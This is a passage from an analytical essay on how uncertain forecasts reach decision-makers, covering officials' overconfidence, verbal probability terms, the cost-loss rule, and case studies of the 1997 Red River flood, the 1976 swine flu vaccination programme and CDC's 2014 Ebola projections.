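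The finding holds well beyond one American university. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a study of the public with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers reduced the error and made people's readings more similar across languages.

Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans said they used the words, then checked them against British and Australian readings. About 40% of those readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain comes from the new ranges for the most extreme phrases, which are wider and so easier to match. A government that wanted to distinguish a 90% chance from an 80% chance would still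 need the numbers.

In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found that people thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). But scientists can agree completely that something has a 5% chance. The IPCC uses separate terms for the likelihood of an outcome and its confidence in a finding, but *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of its special reports, notes criticism that the distinctions between its scales are unclear.

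The lesson for briefings is to print the number every time rather than rely on a glossary. It would also help to say separately how far the experts agree. These experiments didn't recruit ministers, who might read more carefully or have an adviser to explain. Wark's policy officers most often put "unlikely" at 20%, well below the Illinois volunteers' 33%, although the two studies asked about the word in different ways. Still, officials probably interpret such words differently from one another, as the people who wrote the intelligence estimate did.

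### How sure are officials of what they know?

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials to test how well they judge probabilities themselves. The officials were at four defence colleges and similar institutions in Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They came from more than 40 countries, and in most groups over 90% of those eligible took part. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, giving 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

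The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They did even worse on questions about the future, although those questions may have been harder.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a single judgement, this is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

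Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57% of the statements given 90% are true, the average score is 0.354 (0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81). A forecast of 50% always scores 0.250, so someone who knows something about a subject but exaggerates how much they know can score worse than someone who says 50% every time.

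This happened to most of the officials. Their average score was 0.280, and 68% scored worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more probable were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96% would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50%.

Officials who answered in words instead of numbers were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The difference suggests that they were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones.

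A separate experiment tested this by giving two groups of officials opposite versions of the same question. Half might estimate the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 pairs of questions, they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the pairs. This is probably because people find it easier to imagine how a proposition might be true than how it might be false.

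An official who asks only "What is the chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed?" may therefore get a slightly different answer from one who asks about the chance that they will cope. The bias in Friedman's survey was about five points for each version of a question, which is small compared with the overconfidence. A briefing can reduce this bias by listing all the main outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100%.

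### Can two minutes of training help?

Before the officials began, Friedman told a random subset of them that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have done better with less certainty. This information, which included a graph of the earlier results, took two minutes to read on average. The officials who received it had a better average Brier score than the others (0.274 compared with 0.291), and almost all the improvement came from greater caution.

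This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question. They also took the survey straight after the training, so the experiment didn't test whether they would remember the lesson a month later.

Friedman concludes from his results that officials who think something is likely should treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%, and should apply the same correction to other people's advice. This is sensible for quick, untested judgements, but applying it to advice could do harm. People already take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intends. If they then discount it again for overconfidence, a sound forecast of 95% might have little influence on the decision.

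Officials should decide whether to discount advice based on the adviser's record. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were systematically underconfident. A reader who moved those forecasts towards 50% would have made them worse. The analysts made considered judgements as part of their job, while Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly. He says his results measure intuition, which he argues still matters because officials often decide under pressure and first impressions affect later thinking.

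The choice of statements also matters, because a survey full of surprising facts will make almost anyone look overconfident. The 57% figure therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every belief an official holds. But Friedman used more than 250 questions on many subjects and found overconfidence in all 19 groups, so a few trick questions probably don't explain the result. On one of the surveys, 775 people recruited online did about as badly as the officials, so experience in national security didn't seem to protect against overconfidence.

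### Unwelcome forecasts

Overconfidence also affects how officials respond to other people's forecasts. Suppose a minister is 90% sure that an epidemic has peaked, then sees a model result that is three times as likely if it hasn't peaked as if it has. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the minister's odds that it has peaked fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, so it would still be reasonable to think that the peak has passed.

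But suppose the minister's 90% beliefs are right only 57% of the time, as in Friedman's survey. The minister should then have started with odds of about 1.3 to 1, and the same result should have reduced the probability to 31%. The minister understood the model correctly but reached the wrong conclusion because the original belief was too strong.

Motivated reasoning is a different problem, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its implications. A minister who opposes a lockdown, for example, might look harder for flaws in a model that supports one. To an observer, this can look just like the first case. When the Cabinet added no restrictions in December 2021, ministers may have had strong beliefs about Omicron, disliked restrictions, or had good reasons to doubt the scenarios.

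Experimenters can distinguish poor numeracy from political bias by giving politicians an arithmetic problem with a correct answer. For example, a table might show that patients recovered more often at one hospital than another. Some politicians would see the hospitals labelled A and B, while others would see them labelled public and private. The correct answer is the same either way, so if politicians make more mistakes when it conflicts with their views on private health care, poor numeracy can't be the only reason.

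Neither Wark nor Friedman ran a test like this, so we can't tell from their surveys how much politics affects the way officials read a forecast. A briefing can at least make the problem easier to spot if ministers say, before seeing the result, what would change their minds. It will then be harder for them to raise the standard of proof if the result is unwelcome.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

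In five experiments with the public, including a preregistered replication, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found little evidence that admitting uncertainty makes people less trusting (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Advisers may leave out a range because they fear losing trust. The experiments compared figures presented as if they were exact with figures given with a numerical range or a verbal hedge, such as a warning that the true number might be higher or lower.

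People noticed the uncertainty, but any loss of trust was small and came mostly from verbal hedges such as "it could be higher or lower." According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a numerical range made people less confident in the number without making them lose trust in its source. Losing some confidence in an uncertain number is the right response. The hedges may have reduced trust more because, unlike a range, they don't tell readers how much higher or lower the number could be.

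Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison during the pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. Their first experiment was international and included 10,519 people. Ranges around COVID-19 statistics again did little or no damage to trust in the source. Vague statements that the figures were uncertain could do more damage, although the effect varied between countries.

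This is fairly strong evidence for giving a range in a public briefing, but much weaker evidence about a minister in a crisis. Most participants didn't have to act on the number they read, and the experiments measured trust rather than usefulness. A minister might trust an adviser completely and still be annoyed by a forecast of between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day, because it doesn't settle what to do.

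The experiments also recorded people's reactions soon after they saw the number, whereas a minister may work with the same adviser for years. An adviser who forecasts 1,100 hospital admissions looks wrong if there are 1,250, but would have looked right with a range of 900 to 1,300. Over time, ranges might therefore protect trust better than the experiments suggest, provided they are wide enough. Van der Bles similarly warns in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they later feel misled by numbers presented as certain.

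The survey by Christen and colleagues offers some direct evidence, since most of the officials surveyed in high-income countries said explicit uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast. But people may say they value uncertainty and still ignore it when they have ten minutes to decide. To test this, an experiment would need to give ministers or senior officials a realistic decision under time pressure and vary whether the forecast included a range.

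### Charts that persuade too well

Advisers can also show uncertainty in a graph. In *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) used the interviews from their 13-country study to identify which graphs people found helpful during the pandemic. A graph can be popular because it makes a difficult question look easy, and they did not test whether the interviewees had read the graphs correctly.

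Some of the interviewees worried about this. One said that models "can be very persuasive to people who are not modellers", and that people found it hard not to believe colourful moving maps. Another warned that non-modellers always see graphs as predictions. If that is true, labelling a graph a "scenario" may not be enough to stop them from reading it as a prediction.

Almost everyone asked for simple graphs, usually a line showing the past on the left and the possible future on the right. An adviser in South Korea thought modellers were too fond of heatmaps and dashboards, although interactive graphics had been popular in Kenya. In Uganda and the UK, policymakers understood doubling times more easily than the reproduction number R, which also required them to remember that an epidemic grows when R is above one.

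Showing uncertainty was the hardest part. Wide confidence intervals confused decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China, who asked for estimates they could act on. Advisers in New Zealand called the worst examples "crayon diagrams" because the shaded area was so wide that someone could have drawn it with a crayon. Such a diagram may still accurately show what the modellers know. If so, narrowing the band would hide the uncertainty, and it would be better to tell officials which decisions the forecast can't help with.

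Many modelling teams stopped drawing a line through the middle of the range because officials concentrated on the line's exact values. "And what median do you choose anyway?" one interviewee asked. A made-up example shows how a median can mislead. Suppose a model produces three equally likely epidemics, which peak in weeks 4, 8 and 12. Each reaches 1,000 admissions a day at its peak and has 400 a day two weeks before and after it. If the modeller plots the median of the three for each day, the line never rises above 400, because no two epidemics exceed 400 on the same day. An official using that line to plan hospital capacity would expect less than half the peak that occurs in every simulation.

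Modellers in New Zealand avoided this by showing 10 to 15 individual simulations chosen somewhat at random from within a band. Australian modellers did something similar, and officials learned to notice when the curves were more spread out than usual. Individual simulations give a better sense of how an epidemic might unfold, but a small sample can miss rare outcomes. If a modeller picks 10 simulations at random from all those available, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none will come from the worst 5%, and with 15 the chance is still 46%. Planners who care about those outcomes need to see them separately.

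During the Delta wave, South Korean officials found graphs with several estimates difficult to interpret and wanted to know whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking. The modellers switched to a single best estimate for the Omicron wave. This suited the officials' question, but it would have been a poor way to show how many intensive care beds they might need in a bad month.

Several teams added a horizontal line to their charts for a threshold such as the number of intensive care beds. The Australian team marked the occupancy reached in an earlier Omicron wave and gave the probability that the current wave would exceed it. An official can use that probability without judging by eye how much of a shaded band lies above the line. The probability is reliable only if the forecast is well calibrated, which the chart can't show.

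Hadley and colleagues also found that officials had to explain the results again to others in government, often without a modeller present. They call this "re-translation". A graph that takes its author five minutes to explain may not be understood when an official presents it later, so some advisers attached a plain sentence stating the main result and what could change it.

Modellers can also chart how their earlier forecasts turned out. In March 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada presented a long-range forecast of the effects of the Alpha variant. A month later it showed the same graph with the new data plotted over it. One month is far too short to establish calibration, but before deciding how much to rely on the next forecast, officials could compare this one with what had happened.

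## When does an uncertain forecast justify acting?

An official who reads a forecast correctly still has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it is worth paying to prevent. That decision depends on the forecast, the cost of protection and how much protection would save.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. Someone who buys protection pays C whether or not the disaster happens. Someone who goes without pays L if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, which averages pL if the disaster has probability p. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, so one should act when:

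p > C/L

A shopkeeper who can save $10,000 of stock by spending $500 on sandbags should buy them if the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, buying them is the right decision, even though the shop will stay dry nine times out of ten and the sandbags will then look like a waste of money.

The rule assumes that protection works completely, that every disaster causes the same loss, and that the shopkeeper cares only about the average cost. If one flood would bankrupt the shopkeeper, buying sandbags might be sensible even at a 3% chance of flooding. The rule also assumes that the probability is well calibrated and that the decision can't wait. If a better forecast will arrive tomorrow, with enough time left to stack the sandbags, waiting may be better than deciding today.

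Protection often works only partly. If it prevents a share e of the loss, the average cost of acting is C + p(1 − e)L, and this is less than pL when:

p > C/(eL)

If the sandbags would save only half the stock, the shopkeeper needs at least a 10% chance of flooding to justify them. Any harm the protection causes, such as a vaccine's side effects, should be included in C.

### Forty-nine feet

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, across the river. Since February the National Weather Service's outlook had been for a crest, or peak river level, of 49 feet. FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) puts the actual crest at 54.35 feet. The levees could hold back 52 feet, including a three-foot safety margin. The flood damaged 83% of the homes in Grand Forks, and 90% of its 52,500 residents evacuated. MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a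 complicated business* (2009) puts the levees at a little over 51 feet and the damage at about $3.5 billion.

If a river is forecast to reach 49 feet and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 feet, the top of a 51-foot levee is half a standard deviation above the forecast. The river then has about a 31% chance of overtopping it, or 23% if the levee is 52 feet. Someone who hears only "49 feet" can't work out either probability, and might reasonably think that two or three feet to spare is plenty.

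The assumed error of 4 feet may be too small. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Chicago magazine, wrote that these predictions missed by about five feet on average when made two months ahead. If so, the standard deviation was about 6.3 feet and the chance of overtopping a 51-foot levee was 37%.

By the cost-loss rule, a 31% chance of overtopping would have justified raising the Grand Forks levees to 55 feet for the spring of 1997 alone, even if the work had cost $400 million. That is about what governments spent strengthening the town's defences after the flood, according to MPR News. Raising the levees would have cut the chance of overtopping from 31% to 7%, preventing about 78% of the expected loss. The threshold for acting was therefore about 15% ($400 million divided by 78% of $3.5 billion). This calculation assumes that the town could have finished in time and that any overtopping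 would have caused the full $3.5 billion of damage. But the $400 million paid for lasting defences, and temporary ones would probably have cost much less.

### What the town and the forecasters understood

The outlook gave 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount did. It gave no number for an unusually wet spring. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its official review of the flood, describes the higher number as roughly a median. The river at East Grand Forks reached or passed the higher number in that year's outlook in six of the 12 years with outlooks from 1980 to 1997, including 1997.

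*Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) examined how forecasters and local officials shared responsibility in the flood. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page in the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, quotes Pielke's account of interviews with decision-makers in May 1997. Some had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible crests, some had expected exactly 49 feet, and others had allowed for an error of anywhere from one to six feet. The local newspaper called 49 feet a "maximum" on 8 April.

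Forecasters meant the 49-foot outlook as an alarm, and in March the head of the Weather Service publicly predicted the highest floods in 150 years. But 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and Grand Forks had survived that flood, so many residents found the outlook reassuring. According to the National Weather Service, repeating the number made matters worse. The March outlook gave the same number as February's, and forecasters kept citing it for a week after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April, while they worked out how much water the new snow would add. People took the unchanged number as a sign that forecasters were confident in it.

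The forecasters were also more certain than their model justified. It predicted how much water would flow past the town, and they converted that flow into a river level using a curve based on past measurements. For a record flood, they had to extend the curve beyond those measurements. The level they calculated differed from the real one by 3.8 feet. A later analysis described in the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributed 2 feet of that gap to the river's very gentle slope, which makes the level for a given flow vary during a flood, and 0.8 feet to bridges. Elsewhere on the river, crests came within one or two feet of the outlook.

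On 14 April the forecast rose to 50 feet, and by the evening of 18 April it had reached 54, in steps of a foot or less. Each time, the people building the emergency levees prepared to add "just one more foot", until it was too late to switch to protecting the higher neighbourhoods and essential buildings that they might still have saved. None of these forecasts came with a numerical measure of uncertainty, according to a book from the National Academies Press. If the town had known on 14 April that 54 feet was a real possibility, it could have protected those places first.

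The outlook did help the Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for early flood work. Better communication might not have saved Grand Forks, since officials could have known the odds and still lacked an adequate levee. But because nobody had told them the risk, they couldn't weigh it against the cost of more protection.

### "Probability unknown"

The US government made nearly the opposite mistake in 1976, when it treated an unlikely disaster as if it were coming. In January and February, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught an influenza virus related to the one experts thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died, 13 others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had been infected. Investigators found no human spread anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened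 next.

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) to advise on vaccines. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but at the meeting they agreed only that it was possible. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, completed a memo in which he called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918. No new outbreak had occurred since the meeting, but by 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, was writing to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic". He added that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

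Mathews had asked for the probability and heard that it was "unknown". He later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero. That was enough for action, he said, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. Reuel Stallones, one of the experts, reasoned similarly. He considered four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. He thought public health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This in effect sets C at zero, so the cost-loss rule favours acting however small the probability is.

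Even so, the programme might have passed a cost-loss test. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some experts may have had in mind a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that any pandemic would be severe. Together these give a one in 2,500 chance of a repeat of 1918. If a repeat would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 400. Sencer estimated that the programme would cost $134 million. If the vaccine worked perfectly, that would be $335,000 for each expected death prevented, which a government might well pay.

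The possible harm to people who took the vaccine was a stronger objection than the money. At a hypothetical death rate of one in a million, vaccinating 200 million people would kill 200, half as many as the programme could expect to save. Russell Alexander, the committee's most cautious member, told Neustadt and Fineberg that one should always be conservative about putting foreign material into the body, especially into 200 million bodies. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December. It did so because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and can kill.

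That outcome doesn't prove the decision wrong, since a pandemic was always unlikely, at odds of between 2% and 20%. Sencer's clearer mistake was to combine making the vaccine and injecting it into one "go or no go" decision. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks so that they could buy the eggs in which they grew vaccine, but the decision to inject it could have waited. Alexander had asked the committee what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, and received no answer.

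A simple calculation shows why his question mattered. Suppose the vaccine already exists, a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, and vaccinating everyone costs 5 units, including side effects. The cost-loss rule sets the threshold at 5%, so the government should vaccinate. But suppose it could wait for a second outbreak before vaccinating. It would then vaccinate only 10% of the time, at an average cost of 0.5 units. If late vaccination prevented a share s of the harm, the expected harm from starting late would be 10(1 − s). Waiting is better if s is above 55%.

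So the choice depended on how much a late start would matter. Sencer's staff thought it would matter enormously, because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity and air travellers would spread the virus across the country in the meantime. Sceptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller wondered whether the army could do it in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up. Officials also feared blame. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat "in the refrigerator". Medley similarly feared being asked why he hadn't warned that Omicron could be so bad.

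Sencer pointed out that officials did review the programme in June, July and December. *The Swine Flu Affair* replies in its closing chapter, *Reflections*, that the early reviews had little to consider. The only doubt President Ford had expressed was whether a pandemic would come. As long as his advisers told him that one was still possible and its probability "unknown", he had no grounds to change course.

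With an explicit probability, Sencer might have had grounds to reconsider by August. Suppose the experts had agreed in March that the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that a real pandemic would have an 80% chance of causing another outbreak somewhere by August. When August came without one, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2%, below the 5% threshold in the example. *Reflections* reports that the experts thought it unprofessional to put numbers on subjective judgements, particularly in front of laymen, and that Sencer was proud of having refused. But his phrase "strong possibility" was also a subjective judgement, and a reader couldn't tell whether he meant 5% or 60%.

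### Who should supply the caution?

In both cases, somebody had to decide how much to allow for a bad outcome. Forecasters can make that allowance themselves by shading, which means reporting a worse number than they expect so that people prepare for more. Or they can report what they believe and let decision-makers apply their own cost-loss ratios.

The main argument against shading is that people who use the same forecast have different cost-loss ratios. The illustrative forecast for the Red River is 49 feet with a standard deviation of 4. A hospital on the bank would lose so much in a flood that its ratio is 1%, so it should prepare if it stands below about 58 feet. A warehouse there with a ratio of 30% should prepare only if it stands below about 51 feet. If the forecaster announces 54 feet as a compromise, the hospital will do too little and the warehouse too much. The forecaster would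 also be deciding how much risk other people should run. Pielke objected to this, in the conclusions reproduced by Oceanography in the 21st Century, because he thought fighting the flood was the responsibility of local officials.

But many decision-makers won't do the calculation. In Grand Forks, people who took 49 feet for a maximum saw no reason to prepare for a higher flood, and a forecast deliberately raised to 54 feet might have saved much of the town. Forecasters also know more about how their models fail than decision-makers do. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a later review of the disaster, found that forecasters had communicated uncertainty poorly and that decision-makers had misunderstood it, so leaving the caution to decision-makers would not have been enough.

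It is also unclear whether officials want to decide how cautious to be. When the National Weather Service asked people along the river what kind of forecast they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate and others a range or a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, so the forecaster's choice of upper limit would have determined how cautious they were. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Morss and Wahl 2007) identifies a related trade-off in the same flood, between the desire for certainty in a forecast and the risk of missing an event.

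The worst arrangement is for the forecaster and the user to both add caution without telling each other. Suppose a household has a cost-loss ratio of 10%. Given an honest forecast of 49 feet and its margin of error, it should protect anything below about 54 feet. If the forecaster has already raised the forecast to 54 feet as a precaution, the household takes this as the expected level, adds the same margin again and protects everything below 59 feet. The river has only about a 0.6% chance of reaching 59 feet, so protecting property near that height costs about $16 for each dollar of expected damage avoided.

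Once people learn that forecasters exaggerate, they may start to discount forecasts. If the household routinely subtracts five feet, it will expect 44 feet when an honest forecast says 49, and it will be less safe than if no forecaster had ever exaggerated.

The swine flu memos show how quickly overstatement can build up. Sencer turned a possibility into a strong possibility, and Mathews turned that into a prediction of mass death. Neustadt and Fineberg aren't sure whether Mathews was persuaded, hadn't thought it through or wanted to impress the budget director. Whatever the reason, the budget director could not have worked out the experts' estimate of 2% to 20% from Mathews's note.

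In a milder example from the Red River itself, forecasters raised their forecasts for Drayton and Pembina after the ones upstream at East Grand Forks had proved too low. They did this mainly to allow for wind-driven waves, but the waves made little difference and the forecasts were too high. The Weather Service, in its review, defended such an allowance as reasonable. It is reasonable in advice about how high to build, but the forecasts would have been more useful to anyone who wanted to know the most likely crest if forecasters had stated the allowance separately.

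Shading a forecast makes it less accurate on purpose, unlike correcting for overconfidence. A modeller who knows that past 95% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes should widen the next one, because the wider interval is more accurate. It is usually better for forecasters to estimate the chance of passing the levels that matter, such as the top of a levee, and for decision-makers to say what chance they will accept.

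The argument for letting each user of a forecast decide how cautious to be is weakest for public alarms. A siren can't sound at one probability for a hospital and another for a warehouse, so someone has to choose a single threshold for everyone. Elected officials can set that threshold in advance, and forecasters can then apply it without altering their estimates.

MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that the Weather Service has since stressed the limits of its predictions more strongly. In spring 2009 the agency used the weather of past years to plot 57 possible crests for the Red River, and forecast a crest between 38 and 40 feet.

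### Measuring how badly a policy might fail

Epidemics complicate the cost-loss rule because the loss isn't all or nothing. Hospitals can run out of beds by ten or by a thousand, for a day or for two months. Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, offer a measure that takes this into account. The user first sets a limit, such as the number of hospital beds, and the modeller runs the simulation many times for each policy. The measure, which they call expected risk, is:

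Expected risk = (1/N) × Σₙ Σₜ max(Oₙₜ − Dₜ, 0)

Here N is the number of simulation runs, Oₙₜ is the number of patients in run n on day t, and Dₜ is the limit that day. For each run, the calculation adds up the patients above the limit over all the days, counting days below the limit as zero. It then averages these totals across the runs. The result depends on how likely hospitals are to overflow, by how much and for how long. For a target that officials want to reach, such as a number of vaccinations, the calculation adds up the shortfalls instead.

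Wiggins and colleagues give the invented example of a choice between closing schools and requiring masks. In the example, hospitals have 750 beds, and the model simulates 200 days in each of 1,727 runs.

| Measure | Close schools | Require masks |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak, in patients | 767 | 781 |
| Chance of exceeding capacity | 49% | 53% |
| Peak exceeded in the worst 2.5% of runs | 1,533 | 1,452 |
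| Expected risk, in patient-days above capacity | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Reduction in expected risk compared with doing nothing | 91.5% | 92.8% |

The expected risk is lower with masks than with school closures, although closures look better in the first two rows. With masks, the epidemic rises and falls faster, so hospitals spend less time over capacity.

The average peaks are also misleading because they make the shortage look small. They exceed capacity by only 17 and 31 patients because runs with empty beds offset runs with too many patients. But a hospital can't treat this winter's patients in beds that would have been free in a milder epidemic. Expected risk avoids this error by counting a run with spare beds as a shortage of zero.

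The last row of the table, which the toolkit calls the policy risk impact, is easier to interpret than a figure like 3,267, but it can make policies look too similar. The gap between 91.5% and 92.8% looks trivial because both are measured against doing nothing, which has an expected risk of 45,513. Yet masks leave about 15% less risk than closing schools.

Wiggins and colleagues state two assumptions behind the expected risk measure. It treats a certain excess of 10 patients over the limit the same as an even chance of 0 or 20, and one extra patient for 100 days the same as ten extra for ten days. Real hospitals might find room for one extra patient almost indefinitely but collapse if 100 arrived at once. Wiggins and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with a higher limit, such as 1,000 beds, to see which policy does better in the most dangerous situations. They also chart the limit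 alongside the range of outcomes, and advise against using expected risk alone.

The measure also leaves out the policies' expense and disruption, which officials would have to weigh separately. Closing schools disrupts people's lives in very different ways from requiring masks. In this example, masks prevent about 42,000 patient-days above capacity. If officials would pay $1,000 to avoid each one, masks are worth requiring as long as their total cost, including a dollar value for the inconvenience, is less than about $42 million. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the reduction in expected risk replacing p times L.

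If the simulations used to calculate expected risk are as overconfident as many COVID-19 forecasts were, they will include too few disasters and make every policy look safer than it is. Wiggins and colleagues developed the toolkit with feedback from workshops for nine modellers and seven decision-makers, who found different parts of it useful. The researchers did not test whether the toolkit led anyone to a better decision.

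## What happens when a forecast changes what it predicts?

A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it makes it less likely to come true, and self-fulfilling if their response makes it more likely. Both effects are called reflexivity. If a minister announces that a hospital will be full on Friday, patients may go elsewhere and leave it half empty. If the minister announces that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Forecasts of powerful AI might similarly encourage countries to race to build it. A forecast of rain doesn't have this problem, because how people respond doesn't change whether it rains.

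### The announcement that comes true

Suppose a disease will kill 100,000 people if nobody takes precautions, and each death the government forecasts frightens people into preventing 0.6 deaths. If the government announces f deaths, the number who die is:

D = 100,000 − 0.6f

If the government announces 100,000 deaths, 40,000 people die and the forecast looks wildly exaggerated. If it announces 40,000, people relax and 76,000 die. The forecast comes true only if the government announces 100,000/1.6, or 62,500, deaths.

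A forecast of 62,500 is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after people respond to it. If the disease returned every year and the government always announced the previous year's death toll as its forecast, the forecasts would approach 62,500, with each error 60% as large as the last. If each forecast death prevented more than one actual death, the errors would grow instead.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies the same problem in machine learning. It calls a model "performatively stable" if the model is still the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares such a model to an echo chamber, because nothing its users observe gives them a reason to change it. Both papers distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest error once everyone has responded.

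When a forecast affects its own outcome, paying or promoting forecasters for accuracy can reward them for announcing the wrong probability. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, so that the chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the chance a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50%, the real chance is also 50%, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Announcing 100% raises the real chance to only 80%, but improves the expected score to 0.20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can favor a forecast that doesn't match the chance it produces, even when exactly one forecast would match.

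A forecast can also score well for accuracy and still lead to a worse result. In the epidemic example, the accurate announcement leads to 22,500 more deaths than the exaggerated one. A government that cared only about this epidemic would exaggerate. But people would notice that the forecast was 60,000 too high. If they then responded a third as strongly, announcing 100,000 deaths would lead to 80,000 in each later epidemic. Over three epidemics, exaggerated forecasts would lead to 200,000 deaths and accurate ones to 187,500.

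The government may be able to avoid this choice by making its forecast conditional. It could announce that 100,000 people will die if nobody takes precautions and 40,000 if most people do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a "prophet's dilemma", in which officials act only if forecasters predict that COVID-19 will spread widely, and their action always works. Neither "it will spread" nor "it won't" can come true, but "it will spread if you do nothing, and it won't if you act" is correct whatever the officials decide.

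Making a forecast conditional on stated assumptions stops it from undermining itself only if those assumptions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. An epidemic scenario that specifies government policy but not private caution can still prove wrong because it frightens people into staying at home.

### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola, far more than in any earlier outbreak. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a famous conditional projection of cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues made the projection in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, using a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse.

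The model divides patients into three groups. On average, a patient in hospital infects 0.12 other people, a patient isolated at home or elsewhere in the community infects 0.18, and a patient with no effective isolation infects 1.8. Meltzer and colleagues adjusted these averages, the share of patients in each group, and the number of cases arriving from outside until they judged by eye that the model's output matched the reported cases.

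In the model, 10% of Liberia's patients were in hospital in late August and 8% were isolated elsewhere. On average, a hospital patient infected 0.12 others, a patient isolated elsewhere infected 0.18, and any other patient infected 1.8. The average across all patients was therefore about 1.5, and cases doubled every 15 to 20 days. With 25% in hospital and 45% isolated elsewhere, the average would fall to 0.65 and the epidemic would die out. CDC aimed to isolate 70% of patients, although by these numbers the epidemic would start to shrink once about half were isolated.

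Many cases went unreported. To estimate how many, Meltzer and colleagues compared the model's figure of 143 hospital beds in use in Liberia on 28 August with experts' estimate of 320. They set the correction factor at 2.5, though 320 divided by 143 is only about 2.2. They then applied this factor, based on a single day in Liberia, to both countries for the next five months.

If trends continued without new interventions or changes in behaviour, the model projected 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting. The two figures differ only by that correction, so they are not the ends of a prediction interval, though they look like it. The growth rate was at least as uncertain as the correction. Liberia's projected 6,000 cases at the end of September would become about 290,000 by 20 January if they doubled every 20 days, and about a million if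 they doubled every 15. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that it might be better to limit projections to about three months.

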